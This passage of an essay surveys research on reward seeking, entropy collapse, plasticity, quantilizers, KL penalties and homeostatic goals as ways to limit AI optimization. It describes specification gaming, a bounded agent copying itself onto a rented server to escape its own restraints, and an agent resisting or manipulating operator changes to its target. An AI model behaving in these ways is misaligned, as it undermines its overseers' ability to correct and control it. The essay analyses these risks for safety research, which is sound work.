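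Teun van der Weij and colleagues, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), developed a more detailed framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They predict that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model. If training covers ten kinds of task equally, a trick that works on one kind helps in only a tenth of the training, while working out what the grader rewards may help in all of it. More varied tasks might therefore make reward seeking worse, although variety often protects forests and food webs.

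Confidence in the example eventually stops spreading. After enough rounds, nearly every answer is correct and half are confident. All the answers now earn the same reward, so training no longer makes some more common than others.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a language model called Beam, gives a formula for this slowdown. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training favors the ones that score above the group's average. The reward grows at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of the scores within a group. If each answer is either right or wrong, that standard deviation is 0.5 when half are right, 0.3 when 90 percent are right and about 0.1 when 99 percent are right. With one constant fitted on a single run, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

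### Does training spend a budget of variety?

Researchers usually measure the variety in a model's choices by its entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where each *p* is the probability of one possible next token. The quantity *e*^*H* is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. It is 2 if two tokens are equally likely, but only 1.06 if one of them has a probability of 99 percent.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of lessons from real training runs, describes an AI search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps. This is another of Bateson's regenerative loops. Training makes successful choices more likely, so the agent tries fewer alternatives, and training can't reinforce alternatives the agent never tries.

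If those figures use natural logarithms, the agent went from about 1.21 options per token to 1.07. These options multiply with each token, so over a 100-token passage, the effective number of different passages falls from about 150 million to 1,100. The patterns in Bateson's telephone exchange multiplied in the same way.

Cui and colleagues found in 2025 that models' performance in such training rose as their entropy fell. According to *No Free Lunch* (2025), they fitted the formula

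*R* = −*a* × *e*^*H* + *b*,

where *R* is performance and *a* and *b* are constants. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1.2. A model with 1.4 effective options per token scores 0.5, one with 1.2 scores 0.6, and one with a single option scores 0.7. Each option the model gives up buys the same improvement, and once only one is left, the model can improve no further.

This looks very much like Bateson's budget of flexibility, but the connection is an analogy, since these researchers were trying to explain and improve training runs, not to test his ideas. Tan (2026) comes closer to Bateson in *The sterile society*, arguing that pursuing proxies removes the variance that long-term adaptation depends on, but applies this argument to culture, universities and cities.

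Entropy can also be too high. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an "entropy explosion", in which a model's choices become so random that training cannot link the reward to the choices that produced it. Developers therefore have to keep entropy between two limits, as Bateson's mammal does with calcium. These limits apply during training, but a finished model may work well with less entropy.

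*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapses also tend to become badly calibrated, meaning their confidence no longer matches how often they are right. A developer who uses a model's confidence to decide which answers to check would then miss more mistakes.

### Can a less varied model still adapt?

Bateson's theory predicts that a system with fewer options will cope worse when conditions change. In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues compared language models trained only to imitate written answers with models also trained by reinforcement learning from a reward model. The second group gave much less varied answers but did better on inputs unlike those in their training, especially when the difference was large. If models relied on varied answers to cope with new conditions, the second group should have done worse.

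A model can also become more predictable without losing the ability to find other solutions. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tested a model on 250 problems, with 256 tries at each. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to succeed on a single try, but the share of problems it solved at least once changed by no more than half a percentage point. This is possible because a model that solves a problem on only 2 percent of its tries will still solve it at least once in 256 tries more than 99 percent of the time. If training raises that 2 percent to 60, the model becomes much more useful, but the number of problems it can solve hardly changes.

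*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) is the closest test of Bateson's idea. An agent had to open a chest, usually with a key, but sometimes the key failed and the agent had to switch to another tool. The agent generally learned to switch when that was the better choice, even though the key had worked in most of the rewarded games. On new problems, training closed 74 to 95 percent of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible strategy.

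But when the agent rarely had reason to switch during training, it became more fixed in its habit of using the key and did worse than it would have with no reinforcement learning. The agent lost flexibility that it seldom used, like Bateson's quiet street that filled with parked cars. Maximizing reward did no such damage when the key failed often enough during training, so the remedy was to change what the agent practiced. That only works for changes that developers can foresee well enough to include.

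### Networks that stop learning

A neural network can also lose its ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) and in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. The network classified 89 percent of new pictures correctly on an early task but only 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler linear network. The later tasks were no harder, but many of the network's units had stopped responding to any input, and its connections had grown very strong.

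Plasticity closely matches Bateson's definition of flexibility as uncommitted potential for change. A developer cannot detect its loss by checking how well the network does its old task, just as the clinic's records from ordinary weeks did not show how it would do in an outbreak. The cause is different, however, because each task in the experiment had its own goal and the damage built up over a long series of them. The experiment therefore does not show that pursuing one goal harder uses up plasticity.

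Researchers have proposed several explanations for why networks lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes the loss to dormant units and other work that attributes it to changes in the curvature of the error that training tries to reduce. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives evidence that deep linear networks keep their plasticity, but such networks can represent only straight-line relationships. The paper hypothesizes that a network needs enough nonlinearity to represent complicated patterns but not so much that it stops learning, which would be an optimum in Bateson's sense.

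### Restoring what training removed

Dohare and colleagues also found a method, continual backpropagation, that preserved their networks' ability to learn in their experiments. It keeps resetting a few little-used units to random values while the rest of the network goes on learning. Bateson thought a planner would have to act like a tyrant to keep some flexibility in reserve, but a developer can reset a network's little-used units without putting anyone out of work.

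Developers can also design training to preserve entropy. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes training that makes some unlikely tokens more probable and tokens in which the model is overconfident less probable. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes training that starts with problems that produce little variety in the model's answers, moves on to those that produce more, and limits changes to the tokens most likely to collapse.

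More entropy does not always mean more useful options. Suppose a model gives one good answer 98 percent of the time, a different good answer 1 percent of the time and nonsense 1 percent of the time. A developer can make its choices more random by taking the square root of each probability and rescaling. The usual answer then appears 83 percent of the time, and the other good answer and the nonsense each appear about 8 percent of the time. Entropy has risen, but nonsense has increased as much as the useful alternative. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* similarly reports that one popular method, which lets training raise the probability of unlikely tokens further, prevents entropy from collapsing but does not stop performance from stalling later.

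The biggest difference from Bateson's examples is that developers can save copies of a model. If training makes it too narrow, they can go back to an earlier checkpoint and lose only the work done since. Canada's fishery managers could not restore the northern cod this way, and a forester who regrets planting spruce has to wait decades for beech to grow. But a checkpoint only helps if developers notice what the model has lost, which requires testing it on tasks it was not trained to do.

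## Would optimizing less make AI systems safer?

Developers who cannot write down everything they want from an AI system could make it pursue its objective less hard. Jessica Taylor and colleagues (2016) called this the problem of mild optimization. A mild optimizer would do its job well and reliably, but without using every available resource or the cleverest possible plan. Makers of chess games do something similar when they limit how many moves ahead the program looks. They want the game to be challenging but not too hard, which is difficult to state as an objective.

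Optimizing less helps only when a proxy's errors grow toward the extremes. A proxy that is never wrong by more than a little, like the hiring test, is safe to maximize. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the plans that optimization finds.

### Why a modest goal is not enough

The American social scientist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives two examples, a person who stops looking for an apartment after finding an acceptable one and an animal that needs enough food to survive the night. Bateson's mammal, which keeps its supplies within limits, also satisfices.

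Satisficers sometimes take risks. Shinriki and colleagues cite studies in which animals that expected too little food tended to prefer the less predictable source. Suppose a bird needs 10 seeds to survive the night. One bush always provides 8, and another provides 16 half the time and none the other half. The bird should gamble on the second bush because the first never provides enough, and an AI system that is about to miss its target might gamble for the same reason.

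A limited goal can also lead to unlimited effort. Suppose an AI system has to make at least 100 paper clips and scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with nothing extra for making more than 100. After making 100 and counting them, it is 99 percent sure that it has succeeded, so its expected score if it stops is 0.99. If a better counting machine would make it 99.9 percent sure, a maximizer will build the machine. It can then try for 99.99 percent, because any increase in certainty raises its expected score.

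The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested letting such a system accept any plan that is likely enough to work. It would then have no reason to raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, but also no reason to avoid extreme plans. Taylor and colleagues point out that the first plan it considers might be to make as many paper clips as physically possible, and that plan would pass. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, adds that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do the job, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

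### Choosing at random from the best actions

Taylor's proposal, the quantilizer, limits how unusual the system's choices can be. The designer picks a base distribution, which lists possible actions and gives each a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks these actions by how well they meet its objective and keeps actions from the top of the ranking until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction, *q*. It then picks one at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

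If an action has base probability *p*(*a*), the quantilizer takes it with probability *p*(*a*)/*q* if it is in the top fraction and never takes it otherwise. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If *h*(*a*) is the harm an action does, which is never below zero, then

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*)*h*(*a*).

The sum is the expected harm of choosing an action at random from the base distribution. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely actions and one of them is catastrophic. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the 1,000 highest-scoring actions. The risk of catastrophe rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 if the catastrophic action is among them, and falls to zero if it isn't. A maximizer would certainly take the catastrophic action if it scored highest.

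The designer doesn't need to know which action is catastrophic or why. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under the same limit on harm. The quantilizer already gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a simple way to approximate this, best-of-*n* sampling from the base distribution. With 100 draws, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely, so the limit on harm is the same as for *q* = 0.01. With 24 million draws, the limit is useless unless catastrophes are much rarer than 1 in 24 million.

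### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee depends on a trustworthy base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where one would come from. The distribution also has to contain good solutions. Suppose a fraction *c* of the base actions are catastrophic and a fraction *s* solve the task. The designer has to set *q* no higher than about *s* to be reasonably sure of solving the task, and the risk can then be as high as *c*/*s*.

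With *c* at 1 in 100,000, a task that 1 in 100 ordinary actions would solve carries a risk of at most 1 in 1,000. But if only one in a million would solve it, *c*/*s* is 10, which doesn't limit the risk because a probability can't exceed 1. *Recursive Quantilizers II* gives this as a reason to doubt that quantilizers are the right starting point for aiming at a narrow target. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a system that takes a single action a good person might take is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

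A base distribution can also look safe because its benefits offset its harms on average. Suppose half of a trader's ordinary deals gain a million dollars and half lose a million, for reasons the objective leaves out. The average deal breaks even, but the quantilizer might choose only from the losing half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that the guarantee holds only if there is an upper limit on how much good the factors omitted from the objective can do. If those factors can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

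Long jobs weaken the guarantee further. If each decision carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, 1,000 independent decisions carry a 63 percent chance of at least one, compared with 1 percent for the base distribution. Steps that are harmless alone may also be dangerous together. If a catastrophe requires ten particular steps in a row, a system that quantilizes each step with *q* = 0.5 can make the sequence 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. Quantilizing complete plans would again limit the increase to a factor of 2, but the system would have to compare whole plans in advance.

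Carey also tested quantilizers in three computer games, giving each program a flawed objective. A car was meant to reach a finish line, but its objective rewarded being far to the right. A hopping robot was meant to travel forward, but its objective rewarded leaning forward. A pinball program was meant to score highly without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but its objective counted only the score. The programs trained to maximize these objectives parked the car on the right-hand hill, toppled the robot and trapped the ball.

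Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the best-scoring human games, and they did better than the maximizers in all three cases. But a quantilizer clearly beat a program that imitated all the human games in only one case, the hopping robot with *q* = 0.01. With the car and the pinball table, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, so a developer would have done better not to use the objective at all, even though pinball was the only game in which the guarantee applied.

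### Penalties for leaving familiar behavior

Developers who train chatbots with a reward model often use a softer restraint. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximizes

average reward − *β* × (distance from the starting model),

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure that OpenAI's researchers used in their overoptimization experiments. *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that this penalty and the quantilizer belong to the same family. The KL penalty depends on the average logarithm of the change in likelihood, while the quantilizer limits the largest change.

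The difference matters if a proxy's errors are rare but enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. It proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL penalty and almost no real improvement.

In this invented example, the reward model overrates some answers by *t* points or more, and the starting model produces such answers with probability 1/*t*². The new model differs only in producing these answers more often, which raises its average reward by 100 points. The last column uses the chi-squared divergence, which averages the change in likelihood rather than the logarithm of that change.

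| Error (points) | Chance before | Chance after | Times likelier | KL divergence | Square root of chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 1 million | 0.13 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | 0.0017 | 100 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 1 million | 10 billion | 0.00002 | 100 |

The worse the error, the smaller the KL penalty for the same 100 points. If the probability of an error fell exponentially, as *e*^(−*t*), the KL divergence would be about 100 in every row. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would rule out all three rows, because it can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely.

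Kwa and colleagues then looked for such errors in two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of random and chatbot-written texts and searched for texts with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, for which the KL penalty works better. But nobody can search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, and later reward models may behave differently. The proof also shows only that these bad policies (rules for choosing what to do) exist, not that training would find them.

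Capping the reward would remove the enormous errors, but it can distort the objective. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose reward would then be the same for a huge loss and an even larger one.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used the chi-squared divergence and broadened the penalty. The usual penalty compares the actions of the new and old policies, while theirs also compares how often each policy reaches each situation. In one of their simulations, a program gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and its objective puts too much weight on saving money. Each dose can be close to the usual one but slightly too small, and the patient's blood sugar can still drift far outside the healthy range. This drift sharply raises a penalty on unusual blood sugar but hardly affects a penalty on unusual doses.

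They proved a guarantee for any proxy that correlates with the true reward under the old policy. If the correlation is *r*, the chi-squared divergence is *χ*², and gains are in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)*χ*²)) / *r*.

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If *χ*² is 4, the square-root term is 1.2, and the true reward must rise by at least 1 standard deviation. If *χ*² is 25, the term is 3, and the true reward might fall by as much as 1.25 standard deviations.

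The table gives true rewards in their five test environments, where higher (or less negative) is better. The traffic and blood sugar figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Old policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood sugar | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
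| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty was much worse than not training at all. Most of the advantage over the usual penalty seems to come from including situations, not from the chi-squared divergence. A KL penalty that included situations did almost as well on blood sugar (−48.9), and one on situations alone gave the best pandemic result of any penalty (−10.24). For the chatbot, where penalizing actions and penalizing situations are equivalent, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. These figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer normally couldn't measure.

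These restraints all keep a system close to its past behavior, which protects people from strange plans but does little for flexibility. A fishery manager who was penalized for departing from his usual quota of 100 tons would be slow to cut it after a bad year, and the fish stock would keep shrinking.

### Keeping other goals within reach

Designers can also penalize a system for its effects on the world. Taylor and colleagues discuss a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to penalize the difference between the world as it is and as it would be if the system had done nothing. But this penalizes good effects too, so a robot that built a house could reduce its penalty by keeping the owner from moving in.

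In 2019 Alexander Turner, whose thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also covers quantilizers, proposed a different penalty with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes changes in what the agent is *able* to do. The designer gives it a set of extra goals, which it doesn't pursue. Before each action, it estimates how well it could achieve each of them afterwards, and how well it could achieve them if it did nothing now. The score of an action *a* is

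*R*(*a*) − *λ* × average of |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|.

*R*(*a*) is the reward for the main task, *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could do on extra goal *i*, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a warehouse robot can take a shortcut worth 10 points by pushing a crate into a corner, where it will be stuck permanently. A longer route is worth 9 and leaves the crate alone. The robot has three extra goals, on which it could now score 9, 9 and 6. The last two involve moving the crate, so the shortcut would reduce those scores to zero. The average change is (0 + 9 + 6)/3 = 5. If *λ* is 1, the shortcut scores 10 − 5 = 5, and the robot takes the longer route.

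Nobody has to tell the robot that the crate matters. In small grid worlds, Turner and his colleagues found that the method prevented several kinds of damage even when they generated the extra goals at random. In a 2020 test in SafeLife, a larger game with complicated patterns that are easy to destroy, the method needed only one random goal to avoid many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

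This method comes closer than the other proposals to protecting what Bateson called flexibility, because it keeps options open without predicting which one somebody will need. But it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, since an agent that could suddenly do far more might be hard to control, whereas Bateson wanted planners to create flexibility. It also protects only the agent's own options, so a robot with a master key could lock every door in a building without losing any ability of its own.

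### Is the cost too high?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers making agents optimize less strongly while they work, but concludes that the added safety probably would not justify the lost performance. The restraint applies to all of an agent's planning, so it weakens useful plans along with harmful ones. The report describes training agents to care only about the near future as somewhat more promising. This also lowers performance, but researchers may be able to reduce that loss.

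In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers need to limit optimization because no training objective captures everything its developers intend and no trained model satisfies its objective perfectly. Beyond some point, further optimization may make a system worse, and they argue that nobody can locate that point in advance. They fear that highly capable systems past that point would resist correction. They propose stopping training early or using models with less capacity.

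These positions can both be right, because DeepMind's objection concerns how hard a system optimizes while it works, and Maier and colleagues are discussing training. But if nobody can tell where the breaking point is, as Maier and colleagues argue, developers can't know how early to stop, which makes the proposal hard to apply. Developers can sometimes find the breaking point by testing, as when OpenAI's researchers used a larger reward model to measure when a smaller one stopped being useful. Such testing requires a better judge than the proxy, which developers may not have for the most capable systems.

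*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result in a model where an agent has an imperfect proxy for its designers' goals. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the designers supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want. With a suitable proxy and tight enough limits on its abilities, an agent can still improve on the present. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". A useful level of restraint therefore exists in the model, but a developer would still have to find it for a real system.

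Raising a quantilizer's *q* from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the limit on harm ten times stricter, but how much performance is lost depends on the task.

| Task | Result with *q* = 0.01 | Result with *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 | Average score of 99.5 | Average score of 95 |
| Puzzle that 1 in 10,000 actions solves | Solved 1 percent of the time | Solved 0.1 percent of the time |

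For the first task, the extra safety reduces performance only slightly because many actions are nearly as good as the best. For the puzzle, it eliminates nine tenths of the successes. DeepMind's objection is therefore strongest for hard scientific problems, which are among the main reasons to build very capable systems. It is weaker for everyday work such as planning a delivery route, where a slightly worse plan will usually do.

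### What do ecological optima contribute?

Bateson's examples of calcium and oxygen illustrate the idea of a best amount, but they are not a reason to make an AI system optimize less. Too much calcium harms an animal no matter how accurately anyone measures it, whereas in these models too much optimization harms people only because the proxy is wrong.

Fisheries come closer to providing a reason. Managers who keep 600 tons of the example stock in the water instead of 500 give up only 4 percent of the catch, because the growth curve is nearly flat at the top, and they gain a margin against bad years. Similarly, an AI loses little by optimizing less on tasks with many nearly equal solutions. This isn't true of the puzzle, where an almost correct answer is useless.

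Bateson's claim about flexibility supports attainable utility preservation better than it supports mild optimization. A mild optimizer can still use up a reserve of flexibility, although it may take longer, if its objective doesn't include preserving that reserve, and even a strong optimizer might protect the reserve well if its designers included this in the objective.

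## Can AI agents hold quantities at a target instead of maximizing them?

A mild optimizer still has a goal where more is always better, but it pursues that goal less intensely. Designers can build an upper limit into the goal, so that the agent is penalized for too much as well as too little. Bateson thought mammals had to treat their supplies this way. Researchers have trained simple programs to pursue goals like this, but two language models that were only told the rules often failed after starting well.

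### Rewarding the return to a set value

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, set out a method for this as a theory of how animals learn. Each of the animal's needs has a set value. Its "drive" measures how far all its needs together are from their set values, and the reward for an action is the amount by which the drive falls. In a simple version, the drive is the sum of the squared deviations:

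*D* = Σ (set value − current level)².

Suppose an animal needs 10 units each of food and water, and has 9 of food and 4 of water. Its drive is 1² + 6² = 37.

| What the animal takes | Food | Water | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of water | 9 | 5 | 26 | 11 |
| One unit of food instead | 10 | 4 | 36 | 1 |
| A second unit of food | 11 | 4 | 37 | −1 |

The animal gains most from the scarcer good, and it loses by eating past 10.

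This animal is still maximizing its reward. Keramati and Gutkin proved that doing so also keeps it as close as possible to its set values over time, provided that it cares less about later rewards than earlier ones. If each reward counts *γ* times as much as the one before, with *γ* below 1, the total is

Σ *γ*ᵗ(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁) = *D*₀ − (1 − *γ*)(*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …).

The animal cannot change its starting drive, *D*₀, so it earns the most by keeping every later drive low. If *γ* were 1, only the first and last drives would matter. An animal whose drive rose from 37 to 100 and then fell to 0 would earn −63 + 100 = 37, the same as one whose drive went straight to 0. With *γ* at 0.9, the first animal would earn only −63 + 90 = 27.

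The method improves on a thermostat because the agent can learn to act before an error occurs. Keramati and Gutkin's model reproduces the results of an experiment in which researchers gave animals ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after the same cue every day. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal.

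Learning by trial and error can be dangerous if some levels are fatal. In one simulation, 100,000 agents started 30 units from their set value and moved one unit at a time. None strayed further than 61 units in 1,500 steps, because each step away brought a small punishment that they learned from. But this learning would not save an animal that dies at 50 units, or one that can cross the whole range in a single step.

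An agent can also misjudge what it takes in. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that animals estimate a food's effect from its taste, because digestion is too slow to guide them. They suggest this explains why animals want saccharin, which has no calories. Imagine an animal that is 6 units short of sugar and finds a sweetener that tastes like one unit but supplies none. The first mouthful earns a reward of 6² − 5² = 11. Its blood sugar has not risen, so the next mouthful also earns 11, and the animal never has a reason to stop. A target therefore restrains an agent only if the agent measures both the quantity and its own effect on it reasonably well.

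### Four needs on one grid

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, tested agents with several needs at once. Each agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner, and had an internal level for each resource. Every level started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell slightly at each step, so an agent that stayed beside one resource would run short of the other three. The agent had 30,000 steps to learn, with no restarts.

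The researchers compared two designs of about the same size. One used a single neural network, rewarded for reducing the combined drive. The other used four smaller networks, each rewarded for meeting one need. Each small network scored every possible move, and the agent usually took the move with the highest total score.

The single network learned to hold the levels close to their set values, although it overshot at first. The four networks settled sooner and needed almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when the agent pursues one resource, the networks responsible for the other needs learn about places they would not have chosen to visit.

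Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one level at 20. The agent with four networks kept the other three levels steady, while the agent with one network let them drift and did not clearly recover. The network had never seen such a high value, but the formula for the drive suggests a further reason. Dulberg and colleagues used the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations. When all other needs are met, correcting a shortfall of 1 earns a reward of 1. When another level is stuck 15 units too high, the same correction earns

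√(15⁴ + 1) − 15² ≈ 0.002.

The need the agent could not meet may have reduced its reward for meeting the others to almost nothing. In the other design, each network had its own drive, so meeting a need still earned a reward of 1.

### Language models that did not stop

Those agents learned from thousands of rewarded steps. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised February 2026) tested whether language models can hold quantities steady when they are only told the rules. It tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four tasks, with 10 runs of 100 steps for each model. At every step, the model saw the full history and a separate reward for each objective, and answered only with numbers.

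| Task | What the model had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable harvest | Pick potatoes from a stock that regrows more when it is larger | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| One target | Keep a level near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two targets | Do the same for two independent levels | Both models drove one level far above its target in some runs |
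| Two unlimited goals | Divide up to 10 units a step between goals with diminishing returns | Both models tended to give everything to one goal |

The failures usually came after a period of success. In one run with two targets, GPT-4o mini held both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps. It then kept adding to the second level even though that level was already too high, and the level ended 227 units above its target.

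In another run, the agent began to add more each time, first 15 units, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the level was nearly 11,000 units too high. The task gave 1 point for each unit consumed and deducted 10 points for each unit of deviation outside a permitted band, so the agent gained 325 points at that step and lost about 110,000.

Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar with the two unlimited goals. In one run, it gave all 10 units to the first goal from step 11 on, and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. Because of the diminishing returns, another 10 units would by then have earned about 0.9 points on the first goal and 6.3 on the second.

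*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an earlier account of the same experiments by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that a model usually did not recover once it had gone wrong. The failures occurred while the models still had plenty of room in their context windows, the amount of text they can take in at once. Results improved a lot when the prompt hinted that balancing the two unlimited goals would be beneficial, but some runs still failed.

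Neither account gives failure rates. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averages mislead here, because a run that overfeeds the first level and a run that overfeeds the second partly cancel out. A count of failed runs would avoid this problem, and others can make one from the published logs, but readers can't tell from the paper itself whether failures were rare or usual.

### Why did the models fail?

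Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four possible explanations:

- The models may continue the pattern of their own recent answers instead of following the instructions.
- Reinforcement learning may have taught them to treat more as better when they are unsure.
- Their training may have added different rewards together in a plain sum, which often favors pursuing one goal and neglecting another.
- A long, repetitive task may shift a model's internal state toward erratic behavior, which the researchers cautiously compare to boredom or stress.

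The published runs fit the first explanation best. A program that predicts text could easily continue the series 15, 20, 25 with 30. In one harvest run, GPT-4o mini kept repeating 2, 3, 4 until the end, although the stock was at its limit of 20 and the model could have taken 5 potatoes at every step without shrinking it. That looks like repetition, not maximizing. Adding up points does not explain the runaway with two targets, because a model doing that would have stopped when the penalties outgrew the gains.

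The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* also favors the pattern explanation, but leaves open why the failures happen only with several objectives. Researchers could test the pattern explanation by showing the model the current levels without its earlier answers. The tasks are simple enough to do without the history, so if the runaways disappeared, repetition would be the likely cause.

These results may not generalize. Every prompt included the instruction to "optimise for the best rewards", and the tasks with targets also rewarded the model for consuming. The instruction cannot fully explain the failures, since it did little harm when there was only one target. The models could answer only in numbers, so they could not work through a decision in writing. Both models were small and date from 2024. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models, which are much better at long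 tasks, so it is unclear whether they would fail the same way.

### The case for several bounded goals

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas (2025) had already proposed giving an agent several goals, each with a target, and penalizing the squared distance from each target. A large failure on one goal is then penalized more than small failures on many, so the agent has little reason to push one goal to an extreme while neglecting the rest. When every goal is close to its target, the agent can stop acting. He would limit safety goals as well, because an agent could otherwise use enormous resources checking that it had never done any harm.

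A reader objected in the comments that such an agent, like a satisficer, might build a less restrained one. Suppose an AI wants exactly 100 paper clips in a bin and finds all effort slightly unpleasant. Its dislike of effort would keep it from building a fortress around the bin. But it could rent a server and run a copy of itself without that dislike, and the copy would build the fortress. Having other goals might not prevent this, since the AI could pursue them while the copy worked.

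Pihlakas agreed that this could happen and said he considers bounded goals necessary but not sufficient. He argued that making the copy would have a downside for the agent, because the agent would be responsible for what the copy did, and a properly built copy would share all the agent's goals, including any that the fortress harmed. This reply works only if the goals already cover whatever the copy might damage. Otherwise, the agent has no reason to prevent the damage, just as the gardener had no reason to keep flowers that his objective left out.

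*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) shows how much an agent's behavior depends on what its designers include in its drive. In the paper's simplest simulation, one agent has food and its partner cannot reach any. At each step, the first agent either eats or passes food to the partner, and if it doesn't eat, it has a 10 percent chance of losing its energy. When its drive depended only on its own energy, it hardly ever shared, even if it could observe that the partner was hungry. When half of the partner's drive was added to its own, it shared often and both agents survived much longer.

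The change occurs because feeding a hungry partner reduces a full agent's drive more than eating does. Low energy adds about 2.9 to an agent's drive, so feeding the partner lowers the full agent's drive by about 1.5. Eating only removes a 10 percent risk of the 2.9 increase, an expected reduction of about 0.3.

Another commenter thought bounded goals were a great design for agents that have roughly human intelligence and speed and cannot make many copies of themselves. He did not expect the world to be safe if it moved quickly past that level. This limit seems fair, because Pihlakas's argument is weakest when an agent can easily create other agents.

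### Who chooses the targets?

Evolution gave animals their target values, but somebody has to choose them for an AI system. Dulberg and colleagues fixed theirs at 5. People may also need to change a target later, as a resident does with a thermostat. Pihlakas thinks bounded agents would accept this fairly easily, because they would expect their targets to change and so have little reason to plan far ahead or resist.

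The formula alone does not ensure that an agent will leave changes to its target up to its operator. Suppose an agent holds a level at its target of 10, and its operator plans to raise the target to 12. By the present target, a level of 12 would add 4 to the agent's drive, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change. The designers could make the agent use whatever target applies at the time, but then an agent stuck at 4 could remove a drive of 36 by persuading the operator to lower the target to 4. Pihlakas says that agents should neither resist such changes nor bring them about, and admits that the details still need work.

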